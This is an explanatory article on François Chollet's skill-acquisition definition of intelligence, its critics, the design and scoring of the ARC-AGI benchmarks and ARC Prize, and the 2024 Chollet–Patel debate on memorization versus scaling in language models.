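# Chollet's Measure of Intelligence and the ARC Prize

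## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher best known among programmers for the deep-learning library Keras, was working at Google when he published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and introduced ARC, a set of grid puzzles meant to measure this efficiency. In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a public competition based on the puzzles. Much of the later disagreement over what AI systems' ARC scores mean depends on how Chollet defined his terms in 2019.

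AI researchers usually measure progress by skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Chollet accepts this measure when the task is the only goal, as when someone wants a machine only to play chess. But he argues that skill reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce it by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. To show how simple a program can be if it has enough data, he imagines one that only stores situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With a dense enough store, it would master any video game for which data are unlimited, but it would fail in situations even slightly outside those it had stored. Something like this happened with OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human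 players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chess is his main example. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. Strong play is therefore good evidence of general intelligence in a person. Researchers in the 1970s applied the same reasoning to machines, assuming that a program able to beat the best humans would need planning, learning and the other abilities people use to play chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through moves, and its makers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about thought.

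AI researchers have long complained that whenever a program masters a task, critics say it wasn't really thinking. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses a process with its product. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its programmers, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. Strictly, the argument shows that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, and it leaves open whether a given skilled program is intelligent. For example, a program that reached Deep Blue's strength after a few dozen games would be very different from Deep Blue, even though it played no better.

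### The formal model

To turn this into a definition, Chollet separates the system that learns from the programs that perform tasks. A *task* has a current state, a rule that generates situations from that state, a rule that scores responses and returns feedback, and a rule that updates the state after each response. In chess, a situation is a board position. An *intelligent system* writes *skill programs*, which take in situations and respond on its behalf, and it revises its own internal state based on feedback. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game would be a skill program.

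Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the task produces a situation, and the system writes a skill program without having seen that situation. The program responds, and the task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be full, partial, late or missing. The system and the task then update their states. When the task signals a stop, the system writes a last skill program.

Evaluation covers only that last program. It faces a new series of situations and may keep a working memory, but the system that wrote it is no longer involved. The program's skill is its average total score over all the evaluations the task could generate. Chollet warns against picturing this as a school exam, because a child keeps learning during an exam, which would count in the model as more training with blank feedback.

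The remaining quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of bits s by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chollet writes this length as H(s). H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input, so it is close to zero if b contains a, and close to H(a) if b is irrelevant. *Sol* is the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen threshold of skill at the task, and *IS₀* is the intelligent system before training.

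*Priors* are what the system already knows about the task, as a share of the solution:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system stuffed with facts about botany pays almost nothing for them when the task is chess.

*Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. At each step t one asks how far the new data (the situation, the response and the feedback) would shorten the distance to the solution for a system in its present state, and then adds up the steps:

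$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \big( H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \big)$$

Neither noise nor information the system has already absorbed adds to this sum. Information it failed to absorb counts each time it is repeated. A slow learner can therefore accumulate more experience than there is information in the solution, so E can exceed 1.

*Generalization difficulty* is how far a solution to the test situations goes beyond what would suffice for the training situations. Let *TrainSol* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the situations met in training. Then

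$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet confusingly introduces the ratio as the fraction of the solution that *TrainSol* and the initial system explain, but it measures the fraction they leave unexplained. It is 0 if the simplest program that handled past situations also handles future ones. The formula includes the initial system so that difficulty reflects what neither the system nor its developer had prepared for. If the developer foresaw the answer and built it in, the task counts as easy.

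Chollet uses a small example to argue that the simplest program that fits the training data isn't necessarily the one that generalizes best. The training data are two points on a line, −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. A very short program that fits both is "true if x is above zero". The next point is −0.1, and its label is true, so the short program fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for an uncertain future therefore takes a longer program than fitting the training data does.

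The full definition puts the pieces together for a *scope*, a set of tasks T:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in scope} \Big( \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \Big)$$

Here θ_T is the threshold of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p_C is its probability. GD and E depend on the curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a learner that sometimes fails loses the corresponding share of its score. A variant of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

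### A worked example

In an invented example, the shortest adequate solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two systems each start with 20 relevant bits, so P is 0.2 for both. The shortest program that fits the training situations, together with what the systems knew at the start, accounts for 40 bits of the solution and leaves 60 unaccounted for, so GD is 0.6. For simplicity, the value and the threshold are both 1, and each system has one possible curriculum, which always succeeds.

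The quick system takes in each of the 80 missing bits once. Its experience is 0.8, and its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The slow system needs the same information 3.5 times, for a total of 280 bits. Its experience is 2.8, and its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. Both end up with equal skill, but by the definition the quick system is three times as intelligent as the slow one.

The length of the solution cancels out of the fraction, so the score is the bits left open divided by the bits supplied, or 60/100 for the quick system and 60/300 for the slower one. This is perhaps the easiest way to read the formula. If the quick system reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, its score would drop to 0.3. A system whose developer had built in all 100 bits, which is roughly Deep Blue's situation, would score zero because nothing would be left for it to work out.

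### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. The logician Yuri Gurevich shows in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no program can compute H for arbitrary strings, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Suppose a computable function f always came within N bits of H. Then f − N would be a computable lower bound on H. By a known theorem, every such bound stays below some fixed number, so H would also have to stay below a fixed number. But H has no upper limit, because strings can be arbitrarily complex.

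Gurevich's other technical point is a more serious problem for the ratios. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a constant, but a constant does not cancel out of a ratio. He takes a task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 and moves to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or practically 1, so a task that was rated among the easiest possible is now rated among the hardest.

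That language is contrived, but a modest overhead also matters when solutions are short. Adding 100 bits to every program length in the example above raises the two scores from 0.6 and 0.2 to 1.6 and about 0.53. The quick learner is still three times as intelligent on this task, but rankings based on an average over many tasks could change, because the overhead proportionally raises scores most on tasks that had left the least to work out.

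Gurevich thinks the mathematics serves as motivation and that the approach does not depend on it. This seems right, since nothing in the chess argument depends on Turing machines. Chollet also offers a version that does not require calculating H. It takes systems that can learn the same tasks and start from similar priors, and compares how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill that all of them can attain. Another option is to use worlds simple enough that difficulty can be counted. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) does this with artificial tasks made from combinations of rules, where difficulty depends on which rules, and how many, the experimenter holds back. Its scope is limited, because the first three levels test only new cases of a familiar kind and the fourth goes only slightly further.

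Measuring intelligence also requires choosing tasks and assigning each a value. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective but says it is unavoidable in any measure of intelligence. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would be helpless on the surface of Venus. Human thought is similarly specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He therefore limits the scope to human tasks and argues that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

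He is disagreeing here with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is an attempt to do without any such frame. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and take "wide" to mean all the environments that a computer could simulate, provided that total reward stays within a fixed limit:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

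In this formula, E is the set of environments, V is the total reward (at most 1) that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, the same kind of quantity as H. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue does badly on this measure as well, because it can only play chess.

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", but it is no more computable than Chollet's and still depends on a choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of machine can bring the theoretically perfect agent arbitrarily close to the lowest score, and any computable agent arbitrarily close to the highest. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely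 subjective". Other papers criticize how it weights environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments describable in 100 bits or fewer determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity on which the weights rest. Chollet's formula also depends on a reference machine, so it has the same problem, but he at least states his choice of values openly.

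The two definitions also differ in how they treat priors. Legg and Hutter's measure favours fast learners, because slow ones miss out on reward while they learn, but it does not adjust for what an agent knows at the start. An agent whose designer had programmed in the right behaviour for thousands of simple environments would score well by their formula and badly by Chollet's.

Neither formula takes account of how much computation a system uses. A system that finds its solution by trying billions of candidate programs on three examples has used very little information, so it counts as highly intelligent under Chollet's main formula. Chollet recognised this and noted that penalty terms could be added for computation, time, energy and risk, but he left them out because he judged efficiency with information the most useful target for research at the time. Legg and Hutter argue that such terms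 should never be included, because nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. By contrast, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes limited resources and energy use part of what intelligence is, but nobody can yet measure its central notion, "useful structure". Practice has moved towards counting cost. When ARC Prize reported on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the cost in dollars beside the score.

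Gurevich has a more basic doubt about the definition. He agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad notion can be reduced to this efficiency. He asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed his own model, called educability, about the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

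In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen argues that because children learn better than adults, Chollet's definition implies that people grow less intelligent as they grow up. A defender can accept this and say that adults instead have more skill. Anyone who finds that absurd is using "intelligence" to include what a person already knows and can do, and no experiment will settle which use is correct. Chen also argues that the definition seems unable to rank a student who learns fast but stalls at 90 percent against one who starts slowly and overtakes. Chollet's formula can rank them once the evaluator picks a threshold of skill, but a different threshold may reverse the ranking. Finally, Chen takes the definition to assume unlimited data. This is a misreading, since Chollet's complaint about measuring intelligence by skill is that unlimited data can produce skill.

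Chollet had conceded as much beforehand. He wrote that many definitions may be valid, that his is not the "one true" definition, and that he meant it to be actionable, giving researchers a goal other than skill and a foundation for tests. It has done well by that standard. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists it among five established definitions of intelligence.

The skill-acquisition definition also does well in Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether a system has reached it. The definitions gave different verdicts on the same evidence when he applied them to the systems of 2024 and 2025. He gives the skill-acquisition definition his highest mark for testability and for generality, but only a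 middling one for stability over time. Its mark for testability rests on the ARC puzzles, because no one can compute the formula. Aguilera Briones notes the risk that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and that people find them easy, so a system that fails them lacks a real ability.

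## How the ARC puzzles and the prize work

Whether that defence holds depends on what a solver has to do and who has seen the puzzles beforehand. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical substitute for a formula that nobody can compute. Each puzzle, or task, has its own unstated rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver must infer the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The organisers now call the 2019 collection ARC-AGI-1 because they have since released two successors.

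### From the examples to the answer

Task 0ca9ddb6 is simple. In one of its example pairs, which geometor's *004 • History* reproduces cell by cell, both grids are nine by nine, and the input is black except for two red cells, two blue cells and one light blue cell. In the output, these five cells stay in place. Each red cell now has a yellow cell at each of its four corners, and each blue cell has an orange cell above, below, left and right of it, while nothing is added around the light blue cell.

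Suppose the test input is another nine-by-nine grid, with a blue cell in row 2, column 3 and a red cell in row 6, column 7. The correct output keeps both cells and adds orange in column 3 of rows 1 and 3 and in columns 2 and 4 of row 2, and yellow in columns 6 and 8 of rows 5 and 7. The other 71 cells stay black. A solver that has noticed only that red and blue cells get some kind of border will get this wrong, and a single wrong cell fails the task.

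The solver also has to work out the size of the output, which can be up to 30 cells by 30. It gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*), down from three under the 2019 rules. ARC Prize stores the ten colours as integers, so a program reads rows of digits rather than the shapes a person sees. A file typically holds three example pairs and one test input. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves.

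### How the design controls the terms of the definition

The puzzles limit the priors a solver needs to Core Knowledge, the small set of concepts that some developmental psychologists think humans have from birth. Chollet lists four systems:

- Objects, which hold together, persist when something partly hides them, and affect one another by contact.
- Goal-directedness, as when a line seems to be finding its way around obstacles to a target.
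- Numbers, meaning counting, comparing, adding and subtracting quantities up to about ten.
- Basic geometry and topology, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a shape.

Task 0ca9ddb6 needs the first and last of these. No task needs language or facts about the world. A machine may still know far more than a child, but the extra knowledge should not help it.

ARC limits experience by giving the solver only a few examples of each rule, 3.3 on average in the original set. A chess program can play millions of games before a match, but Chollet wanted tasks for which nobody could easily produce more data. He also wrote most of the tasks by hand. If a program had generated them, a developer could have solved them all at once by working out how that program operated.

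The evaluation tasks force generalization only if they are new to both the system and its developer, who could otherwise build in the answers. The organisers therefore keep some tasks secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private tasks for the offline competition. In 2024 the organisers added 100 tasks for testing commercial models. These are only semi-private because testing sends them to the model owners' servers.

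An ARC score counts correct answers. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by priors plus experience, but the score does not; the test's design tries to limit both instead. The score cannot distinguish a system that a developer has quietly trained on thousands of similar puzzles from one that is seeing such puzzles for the first time. Chollet also conceded that he could not quantify a task's generalization difficulty. An ARC score therefore measures skill, and it is evidence about intelligence only as long as the limits on priors and experience hold.

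### ARC-AGI-2

The controls on ARC-AGI-1 turned out to be imperfect. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that entries to the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49 percent of the private tasks, mostly by brute force, trying programs in bulk until one fit the examples. The 2019 formula would reward such a search, but the designers treat its success as a defect in the test. They also worried about leakage, since four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and returned some 10,000 scores, each of which gave competitors a little information about the hidden tasks.

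The human baseline also came from only two people, who scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks and between them solved every one. Their results show that the tasks can be solved, but give little indication of how well an average person would do.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules more complex. In one task, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In other tasks, steps depend on the result of the previous step, a rule changes with the context, or the solver must work out from the examples what symbols mean. The new puzzles took people 2.7 minutes on average, while many of the old ones take only a moment.

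For the new set, the designers tested 407 members of the public, paying them for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two of these untrained people solved. About 75 percent of attempts at the selected tasks succeeded, so although every task is solvable, a typical person would fall well short of 100 percent. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles showed no clear relationship with performance, which is some evidence that the tasks do not depend on specialist knowledge.

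### ARC-AGI-3

The third generation, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, partly because of a new kind of overfitting. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, in a loop that can produce millions of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this happened to both earlier puzzle sets, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. While reasoning, the model referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code.

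The other reason goes back to 2019, when Chollet complained that his own test was too static and suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to work them out by acting. Each action adds a little experience, so the test now measures how much experience the player uses, which earlier versions only tried to limit.

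The designers screened the games to make sure they were novel and hard to win by luck. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. This practical test, like Chollet's formula, uses program length. Beyond the introductory level, random play should almost never win. The 25 public games are easier than the 55 semi-private and 55 private ones, which deliberately use different mechanics.

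The score compares the system's actions with those of people who also played the game for the first time. On each level, the baseline h is the action count of the median player among those who finished it (the slower of the middle two if their number is even). If the system needs a actions, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose five people finish a level in 9, 11, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12. A system that takes 16 actions scores (12/16)², or about 56 percent, and one that takes 24 scores 25 percent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A system that takes 10 actions would score 144 percent, but the cap limits it to 115. These calculations follow ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The equation in the foundation's technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores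 of up to 132 percent, although the text beside it also gives 115 as the limit.

Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the system finishes the first k, the score is

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that stops after level 4 can score at most 10/21, or about 48 percent, however quickly it played. The final score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system may reason for as long as its owner will pay for the computing.

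At launch, the baseline was the second-best player, and critics objected that this did not represent an ordinary human. Chollet replied on the forum Hacker News that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed, not graduate students. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap from 100 to 115 percent. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explained that under the old rules, one lucky early choice could dominate a level and one poor level could spoil an excellent game. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

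The headline figures for humans and machines are still on different scales, a discrepancy The Decoder pointed out at the launch, when every frontier model scored below 1 percent. The organisers call the games 100 percent solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize counted 145 completions in 342 plays of the 25 public games, or 42 percent, and these are the easier games. The median also leaves out everyone who never finished the level. A score of 100 percent therefore means playing every game to the end about as efficiently as the people who succeeded at each level, which is more than most of the testers managed. ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed this baseline.

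### The prize and the heuristic behind it

Chollet and Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the prize on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million. *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), gives the grand prize for reaching 85 percent on the private tasks as $600,000; Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* gives the original amount as $500,000. Smaller prizes were for the best scores and papers of the year. Each entry ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with a single P100 graphics processor, a limit of 12 hours and no internet connection. Winners had to publish their solutions, and MindsAI, the team with the highest score of 2024, received nothing because it kept its method private.

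Cutting off the internet keeps the private tasks from leaking, but it also excludes commercial language models, which run on their owners' servers. An unclaimed grand prize therefore did not by itself show that the largest models could not win it. To address this, ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard in 2024, separate from the prize competition, where entrants could use any model over the internet and the organisers checked the results on the semi-private set.

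No team had claimed the grand prize by the end of 2025. The 2026 competition offers $2 million across the games and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. 2026 is the last year for the puzzles, and the organisers have promised to pay the puzzle grand prize to the best team.

The prize follows a rule of thumb for research: look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI systems, treat the gap as a sign that current methods lack an idea, and pay people to look for that idea in the open, where others can build on it. Designers of hard benchmarks usually do the reverse and collect questions that only experts can answer. In 2024 ARC Prize wrote on its home page, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet wanted to steer the field back towards general intelligence.

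A gap may not mean that an idea is missing. A system may fail an easy task because nobody has trained it on anything similar, or because it reads the grid poorly, and ordinary engineering can fix both. The organisers now partly accept this. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering had become the main obstacle to reaching the target accuracy on the grid puzzles, but that efficiency still required new ideas. The heuristic is therefore a sensible way to choose what to work on, but a researcher cannot tell from a gap alone whether closing it will take engineering or a new idea.

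### Whether a correct grid shows an acquired rule

A person who solved task 0ca9ddb6 could presumably also state the rule, spot a mistake in someone else's answer and make up a new example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether AI models can do the same. For each of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, they gave five models the usual examples, followed by five separate tests of the rule. Each model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether each of five new pairs follows it, invent a valid pair, repair a corrupted pair, and find a possible input for a given output. Programs checked the answers. Other programs generated new examples of every task, which is the kind of data generation Chollet had hoped his tasks would resist.

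The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks where each model produced the correct grid and the percentage where it passed all five tests.

| Model | Correct grid, ARC-AGI-1 | All five tests, ARC-AGI-1 | Correct grid, P-ARC | All five tests, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
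| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

Gemini and Claude score about the same on the ordinary measure but differ by 20 points on the stricter one. Kimi has the fewest correct grids but ties with Claude on the stricter measure.

Part of the drop occurs because anyone is more likely to fail at least one of five tests than to fail a single test. To account for this, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and ran the tests again. Giving the model each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent when it took a single test five times. The difference nearly disappears (15.0 versus 14.4 percent) when the test of inventing a pair is excluded. Much of what *PotARCin* detects may therefore be unreliability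 that repeating any one test would also reveal.

Beger and colleagues put more weight on contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its program agreed with its wrong answer in only 21.1 percent of cases on ARC-AGI-1. This figure was almost bound to be low, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The failure rate after a correct program is more informative. For inventing a new pair, that rate, calculated from their figures, was 7 percent for Gemini and 22 percent for MiniMax, so these models could formalize a rule and still not use it dependably.

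The researchers did not give the five tests to a comparison group of people, most of whom could not write the program, so it is unknown how far the models fall short of human understanding. The models also ran mostly on low reasoning settings. Claude's result on all five tests fell from 37.6 to 21.8 percent without its thinking budget, so the scores depend on the amount of reasoning as well as on understanding. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a correct grid as proof that a system has learned the rule in a form it can reuse.

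One open objection is that ARC measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet listed this among the test's weaknesses in 2019, writing that nobody had established how well it predicts performance on anything else. In the test's favor, he argued that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other mental work. That is true of people, but applying it to machines requires the same inference from humans to machines that he rejects for chess. He called his claims highly speculative and compared them to researchers' failed hopes for chess.

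The designers now respond by separating general ability from preparation. They accept that a developer can raise a score by training a system on similar games or by writing game strategies into its harness, the software around the model, without improving the system at anything else. In their early trials, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize therefore excludes the public games, gives every model the same short prompt, and aims to include only systems that nobody has specially prepared. It can enforce the first two conditions but has to rely on the laboratories for the third, since it cannot inspect what they trained their models on.

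## The 2024 debate over memorization and scaling

The interview in which Chollet and Knoop announced the prize was also mainly about how much a model's performance depends on what it saw in training. They gave it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it on 11 June 2024 as *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. AI companies were then improving large language models mainly by scaling, which meant training larger models on more text with more computing power. Many researchers thought that scaling, with a few additions, would lead to AGI, but Chollet thought it would not. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, but he argued the case for scaling at length. Both sides made some claims that were specific enough to check against results from the next six months.

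### Chollet's memorization argument

Chollet describes a language model as an "interpolative memory", a very large mathematical function that training adjusts until it fits the training text. In his account, it holds facts and a huge number of small programs, or solution templates. Given a problem, the model fetches a template that fits and fills in the new values. A larger model trained on more data holds more templates and can handle more kinds of problem.

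The case for scaling rests on curves that relate computing power to benchmark scores, and Chollet thinks those benchmarks reward memory. He said that some resemble school exams, and that others look like tests of reasoning but a finite set of reasoning patterns is enough to pass them. Patel objected that leading models scored 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that a model still has to work out how the fractions in such a problem combine. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning, but he distinguished it from building a new program out of old pieces when no template fits. In his view, scaling adds templates without improving that ability, so it raises scores without increasing intelligence as he defines it. He argued that no amount of training removes the need for the ability, because the world keeps changing and training data can't cover future situations.

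As with Deep Blue, this makes the scores poor evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't show that larger models have gained none. To support that stronger claim, Chollet needed a test that models could not pass by memorization, and he offered ARC. A short Python program can solve any ARC task, and children can solve them too, yet models with far more knowledge than any child could not. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people scored 91 percent and GPT-4 scored 25 percent on ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easy puzzles in the same format. Chollet argued that the models were not simply misreading the grids, because a model fine-tuned (trained further) on some ARC tasks could solve small variations of them.

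His other example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, so they must have memorized particular cases rather than learned the general method. The results in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) indicate that memory explains only part of GPT-4's performance. Its accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, the most common one online, which suggests memory. But accuracy also tended to fall as the shift grew, as one would expect from a system that counts along the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes, and it was higher when the decoded words were likely ones. A version of the prompt based on numbers also showed that GPT-4 had the reasoning abilities to decode the ciphers almost perfectly.

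As a remedy, Chollet favoured combining deep learning with program search. Deep learning requires little computation for what it learns, but it needs a great deal of data. Program search, the method behind most early ARC entries, can learn a rule from one or two examples, but the number of candidate programs grows very rapidly with their length. He proposed a system built around a search, using neural networks to predict the next step and estimate whether a partial program is promising. A chess player similarly uses intuition to pick a few moves worth calculating.

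### Patel's case for scaling

Patel thought that models already learned new things. His example was Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and a dictionary, although the language was not in its training data. Patel doubted he could do as much with a Spanish dictionary. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its training data. Patel objected: "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation." The objection had merit, because Chollet could dismiss any success this way and nobody outside the companies could inspect the training data to check. Chollet's best answer was again that models able to learn from context should find ARC's simple puzzles easy.

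Patel also argued that larger models generalize better. Models smaller than GPT-3 could not do school mathematics, and later ones could. He cited grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, finds the general rule behind them. Chollet agreed that models generalize to some degree because they have to compress what they learn, and that larger ones learn from fewer examples because they have more building blocks to reuse. But he insisted that there is a ceiling, because a curve fitted to data can generalize only close to that data. Patel saw no reason for a ceiling. The models of the day had fewer than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, while he put the human brain at 10 to 30 trillion synapses.

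Their exchange about work was the most heated. Patel asked when in the day a programmer at Google does something that no stored template could cover. Chollet said that programming is full of novelty and that an employer would notice a language model in the job "probably on the first day". Patel replied that people also learn through years of drill, and that nobody accuses a child who has learned algebra of memorizing it. He then imagined a company recording every remote worker's screen and training a model to replace them all. Chollet conceded that memory could automate almost anything that does not change, potentially including many jobs, though he would not call the result intelligent. A commentary from the same month, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, sides with Chollet and traces the dispute to different views of how unpredictable the world is. That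 explanation seems right, and it means that language models could have very large economic effects even if Chollet's account of them were correct.

Patel also doubted the score of about 85 percent that Chollet cited for ordinary people, which came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Later evidence supports his doubt, since that score was for the easier public training tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) puts average human performance on the public evaluation tasks at 61.9 percent.

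The disagreement that mattered most later was about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to models. Patel's friends in the field did not think scaling was enough on its own. They expected to add reasoning by giving models more computation when they answer, and by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. They thought this was "relatively straightforward" and expected it within a couple of years. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part" and said that scaling up the memory was easy by comparison.

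### What would have changed their minds

Chollet said he would think differently about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which one adapted on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training data. He was "pretty skeptical" that one would score 80 percent on ARC within a year. If one did, he said, the field would quite possibly be on track for AGI, provided the model hadn't been trained on data meant to anticipate the test. He considered training on millions of generated puzzles cheating, but he would allow the model to write and run code, and would allow some fine-tuning to teach it basic concepts. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in June 2029 than in June 2024. Knoop expected ARC to last for years.

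Patel never named a result that would make him give up on scaling, but he came closest when he described two ways someone might win the prize. The winner might need a new algorithm with explicit program search, which would take the field in a new direction. Or the winner might succeed by applying some trick to existing models, which Patel thought might show that intelligence is largely a matter of steering a model to the right part of what it has learned.

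### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Patel had mentioned the puzzles to friends at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and within days one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had tried solving them with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, without retraining it. He described the outcome in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). For each puzzle, he showed the model the grids as images and as text, along with several worked examples he had written by hand, and asked it to reason about the rule and then write a Python program to apply it. He did this about 5,000 times per puzzle and ran every program on the example pairs. He then took the 12 most promising failures, showed the model what each program had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. He chose the answer to the test grid by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

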